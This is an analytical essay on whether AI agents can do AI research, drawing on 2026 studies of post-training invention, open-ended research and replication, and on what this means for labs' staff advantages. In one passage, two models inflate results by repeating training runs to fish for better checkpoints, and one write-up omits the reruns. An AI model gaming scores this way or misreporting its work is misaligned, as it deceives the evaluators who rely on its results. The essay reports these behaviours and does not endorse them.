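Epoch AI tested this in October 2026 by asking agents to invent a new post-training method. It compared their results with SDPO, a human method from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), a paper that the first two models had never seen. Most reinforcement learning for reasoning, including DeepSeek's GRPO, gives each attempt a single score, which doesn't show the model which step went wrong. But some tasks provide more detailed feedback, such as the error message that a failed program usually produces. SDPO shows the model this feedback, then trains it to answer without the feedback as it would have answered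 with it.

Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of SDPO's improvement over the starting method and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Owen and Bye (2026), in a shorter article with the same title, write that Sol's figure would have been 35 per cent if its method had not slowed training, and that Sol seems to have borrowed from older methods. Epoch AI also tested two newer models, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, and retested Fable 5 with the paper provided.

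| Model | What it had to go on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Older methods only | 15% of SDPO's gain |
| Claude Fable 5 | Older methods only | 2% of SDPO's gain |
| Claude Fable 5 | The text of the SDPO paper | Below the paper's own score |
| GPT-6 Astra | Memory of the paper | Best of the models, but still below the paper |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Memory of the paper | Tried SDPO and gave up |

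The last three rows are the most informative about knowledge held in a model's weights. Astra had clearly memorised something useful, because it searched the starting code for "SDPO" and got the highest score from a partial version of the method. Fable 5.1 tried the right method but dropped it after several bad results. The Glasgow physicists had also been too quick to believe disappointing results. This evidence suggests that a model trained on a paper knows the work more as a reader would than as someone who did it. But these models had learned from the published account, and a company could also train a model on its own code, logs and failed experiments. If that worked, the model would contain much of what the company's staff remember, and the company would still have it after they resigned.

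The first two models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol's write-up omitted the reruns. Epoch AI's researchers caught this by checking the work, but a team with no experienced members would be the least likely to notice.

The test covers one task and sets a high bar, because Epoch AI chose a paper that had succeeded. Many human projects with the same budget would also have found nothing. It would help to know how a group of capable new graduates, like the ones DeepSeek hired, would have done with 3,000 GPU-hours.

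### Open-ended research and replication

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and extra money for GPUs. The people who wrote the original papers graded the agents' papers and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

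The engineering went well. The two agents ran hundreds of experiments, and one agent worked out why four rented GPU machines kept crashing. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey question beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors that the agents couldn't fix. The agents' first ideas were also good, and resembled the ones the human researchers had started with. But the agents dropped their ideas after small, weak tests. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. Their automated reviewers never accepted a draft, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

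Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures. Two papers are a small sample, the graders knew that an AI had done the work, and some of the team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Even so, the results fit what insiders say about tacit knowledge. The agents had ideas and could write code, but they were bad at judging which results to believe and when to change course.

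Some of that judgement may be trainable. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) note in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* that a paper leaves out much of the work behind it, so anyone repeating it has to find the missing details by experiment. They took 100 well-known papers, removed one results figure at a time and asked an agent to reproduce it within an hour on a seventh of a GPU. Another AI system scored each attempt, partly on whether the experiment really tested the paper's claim, and training rewarded the better attempts. The trained agent, Faraday, has 27 billion parameters and hands its programming to the much larger GPT-5.5. It beat both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 working alone on 60 per cent of tasks in a field it had not trained on, though its average lead over each was 6 to 8 per cent.

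Falck and colleagues also paid 20 researchers to rank attempts using their own judgement, to check that the automatic scores reflected what experts value. This gives a company a way to train an agent on some of its experts' judgement. However, an hour-long run on part of a GPU is very different from a frontier training run, and people who had done frontier runs would have to provide the scores for them.

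Newer models may also need less help of this kind. In a contest to train a small image-recognition model as fast as possible, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted settings such as the length of training, while Fable contributed new ideas, according to the LessWrong post *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that these abilities are getting harder to measure. Yet when Hong (2026) tried six models on Epoch AI's own work in November, none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

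### Who gains from better agents

Agents may let a new team do without experienced staff. The evidence is strongest in engineering, where anyone can now rent an agent that debugs GPU machines and runs experiments unattended. If agents also acquire judgement, a former employee of a leading laboratory will have little to offer that a competitor's agents lack. Remembered secrets would also go out of date sooner, because every team would be finding new methods faster. At threefold annual progress, the fourfold advantage lasted 15 months. If agents made two years' progress in one, it would last less than eight. Barring one company would then spread little capability through its staff, although other teams could reach the same level without them.

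Agents may instead mostly help whoever has the best ones. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Anthropic released the two models about four months apart, so a laboratory that uses its own model for a few months before release could gain a real lead, at least on tasks like this one. Companies can also hold abilities back, and Kirgis and colleagues note that Anthropic deliberately limited what Fable 5 can do in frontier AI research. If those limits applied in Epoch AI's test, Fable 5's 2 per cent may understate what the model could do without them.

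Agents also work better with a company's private code. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol chose the settings and GPUs and ran the training script after a brief prompt, though an OpenAI employee later qualified the claim. A new team could rent Sol but would not have OpenAI's script, and it would also need chips to test whatever its agents proposed. OpenRSI, a project that turns published training recipes into tests for agents, lists a pretraining task that takes 18,432 GPU-hours per run, six times as many as Epoch AI gave each model.

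If this second view is right, researchers who leave for a small company will lose more than they do now, because their best agents will stay behind with the chips and the code. Their methods might stay useful to a slow-moving employer for just as long, but would leave it further from the frontier. If the leader improved ninefold a year instead of threefold, a recruit who left a year ago could bring the new employer only to a ninth of the leader's efficiency, rather than a third. The same person might be worth more than before to another leading laboratory, where one researcher with good judgement could direct many agents.

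For now, the second view fits the frontier better. Public agents can do much of the engineering, which lowers the cost of building a competent model, but they are weakest at the judgement that experienced people supply. One sign that agents were replacing that judgement would be if companies with plenty of chips stopped offering enormous pay packages to the people who have it.
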